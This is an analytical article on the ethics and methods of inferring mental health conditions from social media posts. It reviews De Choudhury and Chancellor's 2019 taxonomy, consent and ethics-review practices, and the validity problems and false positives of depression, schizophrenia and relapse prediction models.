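# Munmun De Choudhury and Stevie Chancellor on the ethics of inferring mental health from data

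## The 2019 paper and the research it questions

Mental health inference uses a statistical model to estimate whether a person has or will have a mental health condition, based on data the person produced for some other purpose. Much of the research draws on social media. For more than a decade, computer scientists and clinicians have built models that search posts on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit for signs of depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thinking. These researchers hope to reach people early, since most people with a mental illness get too little treatment or none. But a model can be wrong about someone, it can produce a result that nobody can explain, and its output can reach people who aren't accountable for how they use it.

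In *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (2019), Chancellor, Birnbaum and three colleagues, who had first-hand experience of this research, sorted its ethical problems into three areas: the gap between ethics committees and social media research, the validity of the data and methods, and the consequences for people affected by predictions. They posed open questions and ended with calls to action.

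Two of the five came from computing. Munmun De Choudhury, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, had been predicting depression from Twitter since her time at Microsoft Research. Stevie Chancellor, now an assistant professor at the University of Minnesota, was then her doctoral student. Chancellor's dissertation, *Human-centered algorithms and ethical practices to understand deviant mental health behaviors*, completed in July 2019, used machine learning to study online communities that promote eating disorders as a lifestyle. It also considered how such research affects those communities.

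Michael Birnbaum and Eric Caine are psychiatrists. Birnbaum's collaboration with De Choudhury, through the hospital system Northwell Health, gave the computing researchers access to a group they rarely have, patients with a clinical diagnosis who volunteer both their social media archives and their medical records. Vincent Silenzio came from public health, which studies whole populations, and had co-written a 2012 study that used Twitter to trace the spread of flu symptoms.

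They presented the taxonomy at FAT*, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The organisers renamed the conference FAccT immediately after the 2020 meeting, according to ACM FAccT, so later citations may give either name.

### How a model learns to flag people

Researchers infer mental health from posts in four steps. They collect the posts, label each person (for example, as "depressed" or "not depressed"), train a model to find patterns that separate the two groups, and apply the model to new people without labels.

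*Predicting Depression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, 2013), an early study from De Choudhury's years at Microsoft, shows each step plainly. Its techniques long predate today's language models, but researchers still face the same choices. De Choudhury and her colleagues set out to predict major depression before its onset.

The team first collected labels. In September and October 2012, it offered US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 90 cents to fill in a standard depression questionnaire, the CES-D. Its 20 items ask how often in the past week the person had experiences such as loneliness or crying spells, and total scores range from 0 to 60. To avoid biasing the answers, the team told workers only that the questions measured behavioral patterns, but the same task later asked whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression.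 To guard against careless answers, the team included a second depression questionnaire and discarded responses from anyone who finished in under two minutes.

Of the 1,583 people who completed the task, 637 agreed to share a public Twitter account. The team discarded unreliable answers, which left 554 people, and restricted when the depression could have begun, which left 476. A cut-off score of 16 for depression was known to produce many false positives (people whom a test or model flags as having a condition they do not have). The team chose 22, which classed 171 people as depressed and 305 as not depressed.

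The paper is less clear than it should be about who the 305 were. According to one sentence, all 476 reported a recent diagnosis of depression, which would mean the comparison group had been depressed but no longer scored that way. According to another, the 305 had little or no sign of the condition. In *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013) selected people from the same 1,583 and stated that some of those selected reported never having had depression. The first study's sample probably included such people too.

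Microsoft had a contract for Twitter's full stream, so the team could then collect everything each participant had posted over a year, 2,157,992 posts in all. For the depressed group, this was the year before the reported onset, and for everyone else it was the year before the questionnaire. The team calculated how much each person posted and at what hours, how many followers the person had, how often negative words, "I" and the names of antidepressants appeared, and how all of this changed over the year. With age, gender, education and income added, the team had 188 numbers for each person. On average, the depressed group posted 38% less, used the first person 68% more, and was most active late in the evening, all of which fit the clinical picture.

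A model, in this setting, is a formula that turns such a row of numbers into an answer. The team trained it on nine tenths of the participants and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotated the tenths until everyone had served as a test case, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The best version was right about 72.4% of the time. Always guessing "not depressed" would have been right 64% of the time, simply because that group was larger. Of the people whom the model flagged, 74% had scored as depressed on the questionnaire, so roughly one flag in four was a false positive. The model also missed 37% of the depressed group. (These figures are not fully consistent with one another. In a group of 171 and 305, the last two would imply an accuracy of about 79%, so it is unwise to convert them into headcounts.)

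De Choudhury and colleagues did not carry out the fourth step. They imagined software that would give users a risk score for major depression and, above some threshold, warn them or point them to professional help, but they never ran the model on strangers. The test cases came from the same pool of paid volunteers as the training cases, so a good result there does not guarantee one elsewhere. A later study, *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, found that social media data had low predictive power for individuals.

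Later accounts of the 2013 study give different figures for its size. De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, a handbook chapter reviewing a decade of this research, gives "nearly 400 individuals" and an accuracy of over 71%. Her slides for a talk, *Deriving Population-Level Insights in Digital Mental Health*, give 476 people. The slides match the original paper, which reports that the team selected and analysed 476 people and gives no count near 400 at any step. The chapter's accuracy figure comes from the version of the model that used all 188 numbers, which scored 71.2%, slightly below the best version. The paper's own summary rounds the accuracy to 70%.

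### Three areas of tension and three calls to action

The first area in the taxonomy concerns ethics committees, which review research on people before it starts and are called institutional review boards in the United States. A researcher who only gathers public posts may never have to go before one. The 2013 participants at least opted in and agreed that a computer program could analyse their data anonymously. But the model also used each participant's network of replies, out to the contacts of their contacts. That network averaged about 104 people for the depressed group and about 198 for the others. Those people had not taken the questionnaire or consented to the analysis, but their behaviour still affected whether the model classified someone else as depressed.

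The second area covers validity, data and machine learning. De Choudhury's chapter lists construct validity (whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture), bias, the difficulty of interpreting a model's output, and privacy. The 2013 study shows why construct validity is hard to achieve. It used a questionnaire about the past week, which is a screening tool, and a high score is not the same as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Many later studies used an even weaker measure, a proxy label taken from online behaviour, such as a post in which someone mentions a diagnosis. One reason to include privacy among these technical matters is that a model can infer a sensitive fact the person never posted, so the model's design affects privacy as much as data collection does.

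The third area covers stakeholders, meaning anyone a prediction affects, including the person it is about, family, clinicians, moderators and platforms. De Choudhury includes here the benefits to mental health research, the challenges stakeholders face and the risks of designing interventions. The software that the 2013 team imagined would have involved all three. They suggested it for both healthcare agencies and individuals who want to look after their own health, and a risk score does very different things in those two settings.

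Chancellor and colleagues made three calls to action, which De Choudhury restates in the chapter. One is for *participatory algorithm design*, in which researchers involve the people with most at stake: clinicians, the social networks, and the individuals whom the predictions are about. This goes further than asking for their consent, because it gives them a say in what the model should predict and what should happen afterwards. De Choudhury concedes that most of these algorithms came about "opaquely and isolatedly", without the people they affect most.

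Under *Developing best practices for methods*, researchers should disclose how they designed a study and what decisions they made, so that others can reproduce it, and the field should agree on what good practice is. Disclosure matters for choices such as the cut-off of 22. The 2013 team reported it and gave reasons, so a reader can ask how a different cut-off would have changed the results. Many studies disclosed less. According to *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, a later review, Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed 75 studies in 2020 and found insufficient reporting of methods in 57%. They responded with a list of the decisions and results that every paper ought to report.

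The last call, *Beyond ethics boards*, is for researchers to consider and discuss the implications of their work beyond the normal concerns of an ethics committee, and to treat ethics as a value from the beginning of a project. Committee approval would then be only part of their job. This call is the most demanding and the hardest to check, since nobody can easily tell whether a team valued ethics from the start.

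### Why the authors ask questions

The title refers to tensions, and according to the abstract, the paper "poses questions to be resolved as this research gains traction." There are two good reasons to write about ethics this modestly.

The research combines fields that treat the people in their data differently. Machine learning developed around large public benchmark datasets, such as the image set ImageNet, and gives its practitioners little guidance about their relationship to the data. Medicine and psychology treat people as participants, whom ethics boards protect. In a companion paper, *Who is the “Human” in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury (2019) examined how studies in this field write about the people they analyse. They found five ways of describing the same individual: as a patient, a social media user, an object of scientific study, a set of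 data points or a person. They warned that mixing these descriptions can lead to dehumanization. A rule written for data points will be too weak for patients, and a team that has not decided which it is studying will not know which rule to follow.

The second reason is that fixing one problem often makes another worse. Clinical diagnoses are much better labels than online proxies, but to get them researchers must recruit people who are ill and ask for sensitive records, which creates privacy risks that an anonymous scrape of public posts seems to avoid. Similarly, raising the cut-off on a questionnaire produces fewer false positives but misses more people who are struggling. A general rule would set the same balance for every project, but mistakes that are acceptable in a tool for private self-reflection would be serious in a tool that alerts a hospital.

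Reviewers have to approve or reject a proposal, and a list of open questions gives them no standard for when to reject one. It also leaves the answers largely to researchers, who have their own reasons to want the work to go ahead.

The research that the 2019 paper questions includes its authors' own work. *Machine Learning for Mental Health in Social Media*, a study of publications from 2015 to 2020, names De Choudhury as the most productive researcher in the field, with 15 papers. In 2019, Birnbaum and De Choudhury also published a model that searches patients' Facebook archives for signs of an approaching psychotic relapse, and their collaboration has since recruited more than 350 patients. De Choudhury has also worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on estimating the country's weekly number of suicides.

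Their position helps them judge the methods, because they know the weak points and have published on them, but it makes them less neutral on whether anyone should build such systems at all. They take it as given in the abstract that these inferences "hold great potential", and the calls to action are about doing the research better. Even so, De Choudhury's 2025 chapter still lists readiness for deployment as an unanswered question. It says that a model that detects likely relapse in schizophrenia with 85% accuracy may not help a clinician decide about a particular patient.

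## Deciding on ethics review, consent and privacy

Researchers who plan to predict depression from public posts first have to find out whether an ethics committee must review the plan. In the United States, that depends on whether the research involves a human subject, as defined in Title 45, Part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). It does if the researcher intervenes in a living person's life, communicates with the person, or obtains, uses or generates "identifiable private information" about them. Private information includes behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded. It also includes facts that someone gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public, such as those in a medical record.

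A public tweet is neither of these, so a researcher who collects tweets and never contacts the people who wrote them can usually go ahead without committee review. Birnbaum and De Choudhury, two of the taxonomy's authors, had done so themselves. In 2017 they and three colleagues published a model for identifying Twitter users with schizophrenia. They explained that they had not sought approval because the data were "freely available in the public domain" and they had not interacted with the users. *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research* (Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues, 2023) quotes this explanation and calls the reasoning common.

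Researchers disagree about whether such work is outside the rules or covered by them but exempt from full review. Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze (2017), in *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research*, hold that observing people's activity online is human subjects research, and that most of it may qualify for an exemption covering existing public data. Only an ethics committee can grant the exemption, so the researcher still has to apply. The paper's anonymous reviewers also disagreed with each other. One thought a dataset containing account names might not qualify for the exemption, while another thought health research on purely public posts did not involve human subjects. With so little agreement, it makes sense to ask the committee, because even an exempt project gets a short, simplified review that gives someone outside the team a chance to object.

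A project can also come under the rules partway through. If a team collects public posts and then messages the people who wrote them, or changes what they see online, the project may need full review. Some committees outside the United States also review projects that involve no contact with the people studied. Lancaster University's committee, for example, approved *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), an analysis of people who had reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

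### What the legal test leaves out

De Choudhury writes that building prediction models from data is not ethical just because the data is public. She wants researchers to consider who users think owns their posts and what users think is appropriate to infer from them. The federal definition mostly concerns whether people could expect to be observed. Someone who posts at 3 a.m. about not sleeping may well expect strangers to read the post, but not know that a program could combine it with a year of other posts to estimate the chance of depression. Benton and colleagues cite focus groups in which many Twitter users misjudged how long posts last, how far they spread and what computational tools can do with them.

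A committee has some basis for treating a model's estimate as private information, because the regulations use the word "generates". But the definition of private information describes behaviour that people thought was unobserved and facts that they supplied themselves, and the estimate is neither.

Caution can also do harm. Benton and colleagues point out that more than 40,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, and they say that insufficient research contributes to loss of life. They also warn that poor privacy protection could discourage people from seeking treatment. On this view, using public data can still be ethical, but researchers need a better reason than that the data is public.

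### Quoted posts, leaked data and inferred conditions

A researcher can expose someone by quoting them. Anyone who pastes the quote into a search engine may find the account, and they already know from the paper that its owner has, for example, an eating disorder. Removing the username does not prevent this, so many researchers paraphrase. Datasets without names carry a similar risk. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024), a review of 25 years of this research, cites evidence that people can re-identify such data using material published alongside the articles.

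A leak exposes everyone in a dataset, along with the labels researchers gave them. Benton and colleagues advise teams to plan their protections before they create the data. They suggest restricting access, encrypting the drives, and keeping posts and mental health labels in separate files linked only by an anonymous ID, so that someone who steals one file can't tell which label belongs to which person. For particularly sensitive data, they suggest servers with no connection to outside networks.

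Paraphrasing and encryption don't stop a model from inferring a condition that someone never disclosed, and this can happen without a data breach. In the University of Bristol's *The Data Hazards of mental health prediction*, researchers warn that others could use such models on people outside the original study, who never consented. Their models predict a score on a scale instead of a particular illness, which makes the output less like a diagnosis, but anyone with the model could still use it this way.

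The taxonomy places privacy under methods, which suits inference, but ethics committees may focus on whether people can be identified from the data. For *Investigating the Data Management and Practices of Computing Researchers*, Eickman interviewed six researchers at American universities between January and March 2025. One said that most of a committee's concerns are about whether data is "identifiable afterwards". A committee with that focus would catch a quoted post or an unprotected file, but it could approve a model that infers undisclosed illness and never discuss the inference.

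### Asking, accepting donations or waiving consent

The most direct way to respect people's wishes is to ask each of them. The 2013 depression study did this, and about 40% of its respondents agreed to share a Twitter account, though some of the others may not have had one. Benton and colleagues recommend informed consent wherever possible, with a clear explanation of how the team will use, store and protect the data. Asking everyone takes work, and people who agree may differ from people who refuse, so the model could be trained on an unrepresentative group.

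Researchers can also ask people to donate their data, as OurDataHelps does for mental health research. Owen and colleagues describe a proposal for a platform feature that would let users opt in or out of research each time they post. Donation gives researchers explicit permission, and some donors will also share medical records. But donated datasets stay small. The Northwell Health collaboration has a few hundred patients, whereas SMHD, a dataset that researchers compiled from Reddit without recruiting anyone, covers 385,476 users.

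That difference in scale is the main argument for waiving consent. *Understanding who uses Reddit* argues that going back to ask hundreds or thousands of users is often infeasible, and that current guidelines accept a waiver if the team protects users' anonymity. It adds that Reddit's privacy policy explicitly lets third parties copy posts, but concedes that users may not know this.

In one of the guidelines they cite, Benton and colleagues ask for somewhat more. Where consent is impossible, they suggest that the team publicly state what data it collects, how it protects the data and what analyses it will run, and let people opt out by giving their account name. Some American ethics boards require this. It is better than nothing, but an opt-out only helps people who know the study exists, and few Reddit users check university research groups' websites.

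The practical case for waiving consent is convincing for a dataset as large as SMHD but much weaker for a study of a few hundred accounts, because the researchers could message the account owners. Anonymity only partly substitutes for consent. It protects people from being exposed by a quotation or a leak, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who doesn't want their mental health inferred at all.

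Some researchers have gone further and argued that asking for consent is itself wrong, because a request to join a study could be coercive. Ajmani and colleagues cite six papers published between 2015 and 2022 that make this argument. They reply that consent normally protects against coercion, because it lets people refuse. They found no further justification for the claim and worry that researchers will keep citing earlier papers for it until it becomes an accepted norm.

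Their reply is right about coercion, though there may be a better worry behind the claim. A message from a stranger saying that your posts look suicidal could be frightening, particularly if you are suicidal. That is a reason to word the request carefully or leave some people out of the study, but it doesn't seem to justify studying people without telling them.

Even people who consent may not know what they are agreeing to, since researchers can reuse data for purposes nobody had foreseen. Ørjasæter (2026), in *Governing Ethical Tensions in Youth Digital Mental Health Research*, describes this problem in a Norwegian project where people aged 16 to 30 contribute recovery stories, partly to help build a digital support tool. The team could not say in advance what the tool would become, so it told participants it might ask for consent again. Ørjasæter considers one-time consent insufficient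 for such research and favours an ongoing process.

During the nine months that approval took, the project also changed its legal basis for processing data under European law from consent to public interest. Participants can still withdraw, but the team does not have to delete their data from completed analyses. These participants knew they were in a study, unlike most people whose posts end up in a training set. But the lesson about reuse still applies to donated archives, because someone who gave ten years of Facebook posts to help predict psychotic relapse has not obviously agreed to their use in a model of another condition, such as eating disorders.

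### What users say they would accept

Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, asked 183 social media users in the UK about software that would analyse Facebook content for depression so that charities could target advertisements for their services. Of the 160 who answered, 60% supported the idea. Only 44% of 157 would consent to having their own posts analysed, and 15% of 157 would be comfortable if this happened without their explicit consent.

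The drop from 60% to 15% is a problem for anyone who treats general approval as a substitute for consent. But the sample was small and not typical of the public. Ford and colleagues recruited partly through mental health charities, and 62% of respondents had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough to make them consider seeking help. That arguably makes their views more relevant, as they are the people such a system would look for. A bigger limitation is that the survey was about advertising on Facebook, where 75% of respondents said they described their state of mind to friends only. People might be more relaxed about research on posts they had made public.

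The focus groups that Benton and colleagues cite provide some evidence for that. According to Owen and colleagues, the participants broadly supported using public data to monitor the health of whole populations, provided that researchers concealed users' identities. But there were only 26 participants, mostly young men, and estimating how common depression is in a country is much less personal than identifying who has it.

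### What researchers disclose

The 2023 review by Ajmani, Chancellor, De Choudhury and three others is the best evidence of how far researchers have followed the taxonomy. They audited 129 papers, published between 2013 and 2022, that used machine learning and social media data to predict mental illness. The sample extends the one in Chancellor and De Choudhury's 2020 methods review. For each paper, they checked whether the researchers had mentioned each of 13 ethical practices. They based this checklist partly on earlier work, including the taxonomy and the guidelines by Benton and colleagues, and revised it as they read. They acknowledge that two of the auditors had papers in the sample.

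| Practice | Share of the 129 papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Criteria for including or excluding people | 96% |
| Changing personal details in quotes or examples | 81% |
| Whether the data source is public or private | 71% |
| Interaction with the people studied | 53% |
| Possible harms | 50% |
| A separate ethics section | 47% |
| An ethics board | 39% |
| De-identifying the data | 33% |
| Rules for sharing data | 33% |
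| Consent | 24% |
| Compensation | 9% |
| Data storage | 9% |
| Plans to inform the people studied or their communities | 8% |

Papers most often disclose what another researcher would need to repeat the experiment. That includes who was in the dataset, but it doesn't require knowing whether those people consented. The same pattern appears over time, with mentions of data-sharing rules rising from 11% of papers in 2013 to 83% in 2022 while mentions of consent fell from 15% to 8%. Ajmani and colleagues suggest that page limits push ethics out of papers, and that some researchers think an exemption from review leaves them nothing to discuss.

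Reused datasets make this worse. More than a third of the papers relied on data that someone else had collected, and many cited the original source without explaining how the researchers reusing the data stored, modified or shared it.

For these percentages, Ajmani and colleagues counted any mention, however brief, and did not judge its quality. A paper counts as mentioning an ethics board even if its authors explain that they did not seek approval, so the share of studies that a board reviewed could be well below 39%. One 2022 paper says, in its section on ethical considerations, that its public data and methods "do not involve any ethical or moral issues". On the other hand, a team may have stored its data securely without mentioning it. Some items also do not apply to every study. A team that only downloads public posts has no participants to pay, so the 9% for compensation is not necessarily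 a bad sign.

Overall, disclosure is increasing. The average paper mentioned 5.33 of the 13 practices (41%) in 2013 and 6.83 (53%) in 2022. Ajmani and colleagues project that the average will reach 75% by 2031, which seems too optimistic. They assume a gain of 2.76 percentage points a year, calculated from 2014 to 2022, but by their own averages the gain from 2013 to 2022 was about 1.3 points a year. At that rate, the average would not reach 75% until around 2040.

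The choice of starting year explains the difference. Growth of 2.76 points a year implies that the average paper in 2014 mentioned only about four practices, and starting from that low point makes the trend look steeper. Both dates also assume that growth continues in a straight line, which is doubtful when mentions of consent have not been growing.

The audit cannot show that the taxonomy caused any of the increase. Average disclosure was already rising from its 2014 level before the taxonomy appeared in 2019, and some conferences, including NeurIPS, ICWSM and ACL, have introduced their own ethics statements. The consent figures are the most discouraging. Three years after the taxonomy drew attention to the gap between ethics committees and this research, only about one paper in twelve mentioned consent.

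Eickman's interviews support the suspicion that papers leave a lot out. He always learned more about a project's data practices from the researcher than from the publication. He found his six interviewees partly through his own network, so they may not be typical, but a more careful write-up would not solve several of their problems. Most were unsure how to classify mental health data from outside a clinic. One said of sensor data from a medical school, "this is not health data, but it's health data." The data at first seemed to fall under HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, but did not because the school had collected it for research, not for anyone's care.

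Eickman based his questions partly on *Introducing ELLIPS*, a toolkit by Rocca and colleagues (2024) for researchers who use language models to infer psychiatric conditions. It turns seven principles, including autonomy, justice and transparency, into questions about choosing data and about designing, evaluating and deploying a model. A team can work through these without waiting for its ethics board. That may be useful, as one of Eickman's interviewees complained that the boards "are not keeping up" with language models. This researcher understood that the board would not allow one project's data to go into GPT, but later worked on another in which participants typed their mood diaries into a language model. There may have been a good reason for the difference, since the participants were entering their own words, but the researcher didn't know what it was.

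## Testing a prediction and counting its false positives

A team can get consent, store its data safely and pass ethics review, and still build a model that labels a healthy person as ill. Chancellor and colleagues therefore had good reason to count weak methods among the ethical tensions. Each error is a false claim about someone's mental health, and the person can't easily dispute it if nobody can explain how the model produced it.

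### What the label measures

Nobody can observe depression directly, so every label depends on an assumption about how the illness shows up in something a researcher can record. Hardly anyone has tested the assumption that people who follow a schizophrenia charity on Twitter have schizophrenia, whereas psychiatrists have spent decades testing the assumptions behind a clinical interview.

*Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) examined where the labels came from in 75 papers published between 2013 and 2018. In 27, people ranging from psychiatrists to crowdworkers judged the posts. Another 25 relied on whom users followed or which communities they joined, 17 on users' own statements that they were ill, and 14 on screening questionnaires. Only one used diagnostic codes from medical records. Many papers combined two sources,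 but 33 accepted their first set of labels without checking them, and none discussed which source was appropriate for establishing construct validity. The papers on anxiety never specified whether they meant a disorder, a symptom of something else or a passing emotion.

*Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* provides the clearest evidence that this matters, because it compared two definitions of depression in the same people. The study used a year of tweets from 1,006 people who had also filled in a depression questionnaire. Its model was right 84% of the time when depression was defined by keywords in the tweets, but 57% of the time when it was defined by the questionnaire. Only half of the people who used the keywords scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression.

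The keyword result is partly circular. If a researcher labels people as depressed because they tweet about depression, a model given those tweets will easily identify them.

With questionnaire labels, the tweets explained 2.5% of the variation in how depressed people were, while age and gender alone explained 3.9%. The model predicted social anxiety as well as it predicted depression, and generalised anxiety slightly better, so no one could tell from a high score what kind of help to offer. The 2013 depression study had done better, with about four times as many posts per person, but it did not set aside an independent test group. The 2022 team also used only a fixed dictionary of word categories, and a richer analysis might have found more.

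*I Haven't Been Diagnosed, but I Should Be* defends self-reports, arguing that people are relatively accurate reporters of their own mental health and that clinicians' reports are expensive and require access to care. The second point is important because a model trained only on diagnosed patients has no examples of people who never got to see a doctor. But it supports asking people directly, with a good questionnaire, much more than it supports searching their posts for a phrase.

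### Whom the sample leaves out

Most people who announce a diagnosis on Twitter aren't the ones researchers hope to reach early. The 2022 team points out that they aren't trying to conceal their diagnosis and probably aren't undiagnosed. The problem may be worse for schizophrenia. Owen and colleagues note that psychotic symptoms can stop people from believing their diagnosis, and that others keep quiet because they expect to be stigmatised.

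The comparison group can also be mislabeled. In the 2020 review, 23 papers used random users as their examples of people without the condition. About one adult in five has a mental illness in a given year, so some of those users were probably ill but labeled healthy in the data the models learned from. Chancellor and De Choudhury found almost no attempts to correct for such biases or to check that a sample resembled the wider population. Only two papers mentioned removing spam, and 54 of the 75 used English data.

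Clinical samples also have gaps. The Northwell Health patients were 15 to 35 years old, already in treatment, and willing to donate their archives. A model that works for them may not work for a 50-year-old who has never seen a psychiatrist.

### Whether the model works on patients

External validity is how well a result holds for people other than those used to build the model. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues tested it for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019). De Choudhury was also on the team, so the group was partly testing her and Birnbaum's own earlier method.

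The team rebuilt three common proxy labels with Twitter data from 2014:

- **Affiliation:** 861 followers of the account of an American schizophrenia support organisation.
- **Self-report:** 412 users who had posted that they had a diagnosis of schizophrenia.
- **Appraised self-report:** 153 users whose statements psychiatrists considered genuine. This method came from Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2017), in *A Collaborative Approach to Identifying Social Media Markers of Schizophrenia*. Two psychiatrists read each statement along with the ten posts before it and the ten after. They started with 635 users, so they accepted only about a quarter.

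The team compared each group with Twitter users who had similar activity but showed no such signal. For a fourth model, it used 88 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 55 healthy volunteers. It set aside 20 of the patients and 9 of the volunteers, trained each model on people's use of language, and tested all four on those 29 people.

| Label used in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on the 29 people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy volunteers flagged (of 9) |
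|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 89% | 21% | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 72% | 48% | 12 | 7 |
| Appraised self-report | 80% | 55% | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 72% | 76% | 14 | 1 |

The affiliation model scored best on its own kind of data but worst on patients. It tended to rate the healthy volunteers as more likely than the patients to have schizophrenia. All three proxy models did worse than calling everybody ill, which would have been right 69% of the time. The psychiatrists' appraisal helped the model find patients, but the model still flagged eight of the nine healthy people.

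Ernala and colleagues then read the posts behind some of the errors. The affiliation model had flagged a healthy volunteer who joked about using "my phone in day mode because I am mentally ill". It gave heavy weight to words like "mental" and "illness", which are common among people who follow a support organisation. The same model missed a patient who swore a lot, because swearing was more common in its comparison group. The appraised model missed another patient, who posted mainly about travel and hobbies. The team concluded that the proxy models had learned to recognise the language of people who talk openly about schizophrenia and seek support online, which these patients rarely did.

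The test is so small that one healthy volunteer more or less changes the false positive rate by 11 percentage points. The proxy models also had a harder task, because they were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts from the patients and volunteers came from Facebook. The team argued that language on the two platforms was equivalent, based on a similarity score of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers. But it later treated a score of 0.907 between the affiliation group and the patients as a sign that those groups differed. Although the team calculated the scores in somewhat different ways, this inconsistency makes it hard to know what counts as similar. The difference in platform probably explains some of the gap between the models.

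I would still expect much of it to remain, since the 2022 Twitter study found that the label had a large effect when the platform stayed the same. The review *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders* also found that most studies had no clinical diagnoses, and that the two with clinical data reported the most conservative results.

Current language models handle context much better than these word counts, and one might well recognise the phone joke as a joke. They may help less with the patient who posted about travel, if the posts contain no trace of the illness. A high score against self-reported diagnoses would not be enough to show that a language model works, because the affiliation model scored high too. A language model needs the same test on people whom clinicians have assessed.

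### Whether anyone can explain the output

Ernala and colleagues could trace the mistake about the phone joke because their models gave each word a visible weight. Many models don't allow this, and researchers seldom choose a model because its mistakes can be traced. In the 2020 review, 41 papers explained their choice of algorithm. Thirty picked whichever performed best, and two mentioned features that clinicians and others could interpret.

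*Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders* (Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues, 2019) compared patients' Facebook activity in the month before a psychotic relapse with their activity in healthier periods. Before a relapse, patients used fewer words about friends, which the researchers linked to social isolation. Patients also added more friends and tagged more people, which the researchers said might reflect disorganised social behaviour. Both explanations are plausible, but if more socialising and less socialising can each be a warning sign, an explanation is too easy to find to give a clinician much help in deciding whether to believe a flag.

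### Reading the relapse model's scores

Two measures describe how well a model separates ill people from healthy ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people it does not flag. A model can get perfect sensitivity by flagging everybody or perfect specificity by flagging nobody, so neither measure means much without the other.

De Choudhury's chapter reports that the relapse model detected a relapse 30 days in advance in 79% of cases, with a specificity of 71% and a positive predictive value of 66%. The results in the original paper are quite different from what these figures suggest. Most readers will think the model detected 79% of relapses, gave no warning in 71% of healthy periods, and was right in 66% of its warnings.

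Birnbaum and colleagues studied 51 patients who had each been hospitalized for a relapse at least once. They called the month before each hospital stay a relapse month and counted other months as healthy. Relapses are rare and vary a lot, so the team trained a model only on healthy months and had it flag months that looked unusual. They tested it on 72 healthy months and 49 relapse months.

The model flagged 35 of the relapse months (71%), but it also flagged 45 healthy months and correctly left only 27 (38%) unflagged. Of its 80 warnings, 44% were right. Random flagging would have been right about 40% of the time.

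The confusion arises because the paper treats *healthy* as the positive result. Its "specificity" of 71% is the share of relapses caught, which most readers would call sensitivity. Its predictive value of 66% is the share of "healthy" predictions that were correct. The 79% probably comes from another version of the analysis, shown in the slides for De Choudhury's talk *Data Infrastructures in Context*. In that version, the model caught 39 of the 49 relapse months and raised the same 45 false alarms. The chapter gives two figures for the share of relapses caught, one from each version, and omits the 38%.

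Birnbaum and colleagues say that the low figure limits the model's clinical usefulness, but they partly defend the false alarms. Medical records were available for 20 of the 45 healthy months that the model wrongly flagged, and in 18 of those the patient had documented psychotic symptoms. If those 18 count as correct, about two thirds of the warnings were right. But the team reviewed only the model's mistakes. Symptoms may have been just as common in the healthy months that the model did not flag, in which case the flags did not help to detect them.

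### How many flags are right

Even accurate figures for sensitivity and specificity don't tell a flagged person how likely they are to be ill. That also depends on the *base rate*, the share of the whole group that has the condition. The positive predictive value combines all three:

positive predictive value = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false positives)

Suppose a model really had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 71%, and a clinic used it on 1,000 people, of whom 50 were ill. It would flag about 40 of the 50 ill people and about 276 of the 950 healthy people (29%). Of the 316 people flagged, about 40, or roughly one in eight, would be ill.

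| Sensitivity and specificity | Ill people per 1,000 | Correct flags | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% and 71% | 50 | 40 | 276 | 13% |
| 79% and 71% | 400 | 316 | 174 | 64% |
| 71% and 38% (published test) | 50 | 36 | 589 | 6% |
| 71% and 38% (published test) | 400 | 284 | 372 | 43% |

The first two rows use the same model. When 50 people in 1,000 are ill, there are 19 healthy people for every ill one, so even a modest error rate among the healthy produces far more false positives than true positives. When 400 are ill, there are fewer healthy people to flag by mistake and many more ill people to find.

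The relapse test resembled the second situation, because 40% of its months were relapse months. The team had included every relapse month but only a tenth of the healthy ones. Relapse months made up about 6% of the full data, much closer to the example's 50 in 1,000. All of these patients had relapsed at least once, so the base rate would probably be lower among psychiatric patients in general. The 40% base rate also makes the mix-up in the chapter harder to notice. At that rate, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 71% would give a predictive value of about 65%, so the reported 66% appears to belong with them.

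The same arithmetic applies to the best model in the schizophrenia study. Of the 15 people it flagged, 14 were patients, but so were 20 of the 29 people in the test. About 1% of the world's population has schizophrenia. If the model kept the same error rates in a random group of 1,000 people, it would find 7 of the 10 who were ill and wrongly flag about 110 others. The share of its flags that were correct would fall from 93% to 6%.

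### What researchers report

Readers could do this calculation for very few of the papers in the 2020 review. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that researchers very rarely reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive values, and mostly used measures from machine learning, such as accuracy. The 57% of papers with insufficient reporting each left out at least one of five basics: the sample size, the number of variables, the algorithm, the validation method, and the model's performance. But 67 of the 75 papers gave at least four of these, and the most common omission was the number of variables.

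In response, they proposed a 12-item reporting list. Besides the five basics, it covers where the data and variables came from, how the team checked its labels, how it dealt with bias, how it narrowed down the variables and tuned the algorithm, and what errors the model made. Reporting these items would have exposed many of the problems with proxy labels.

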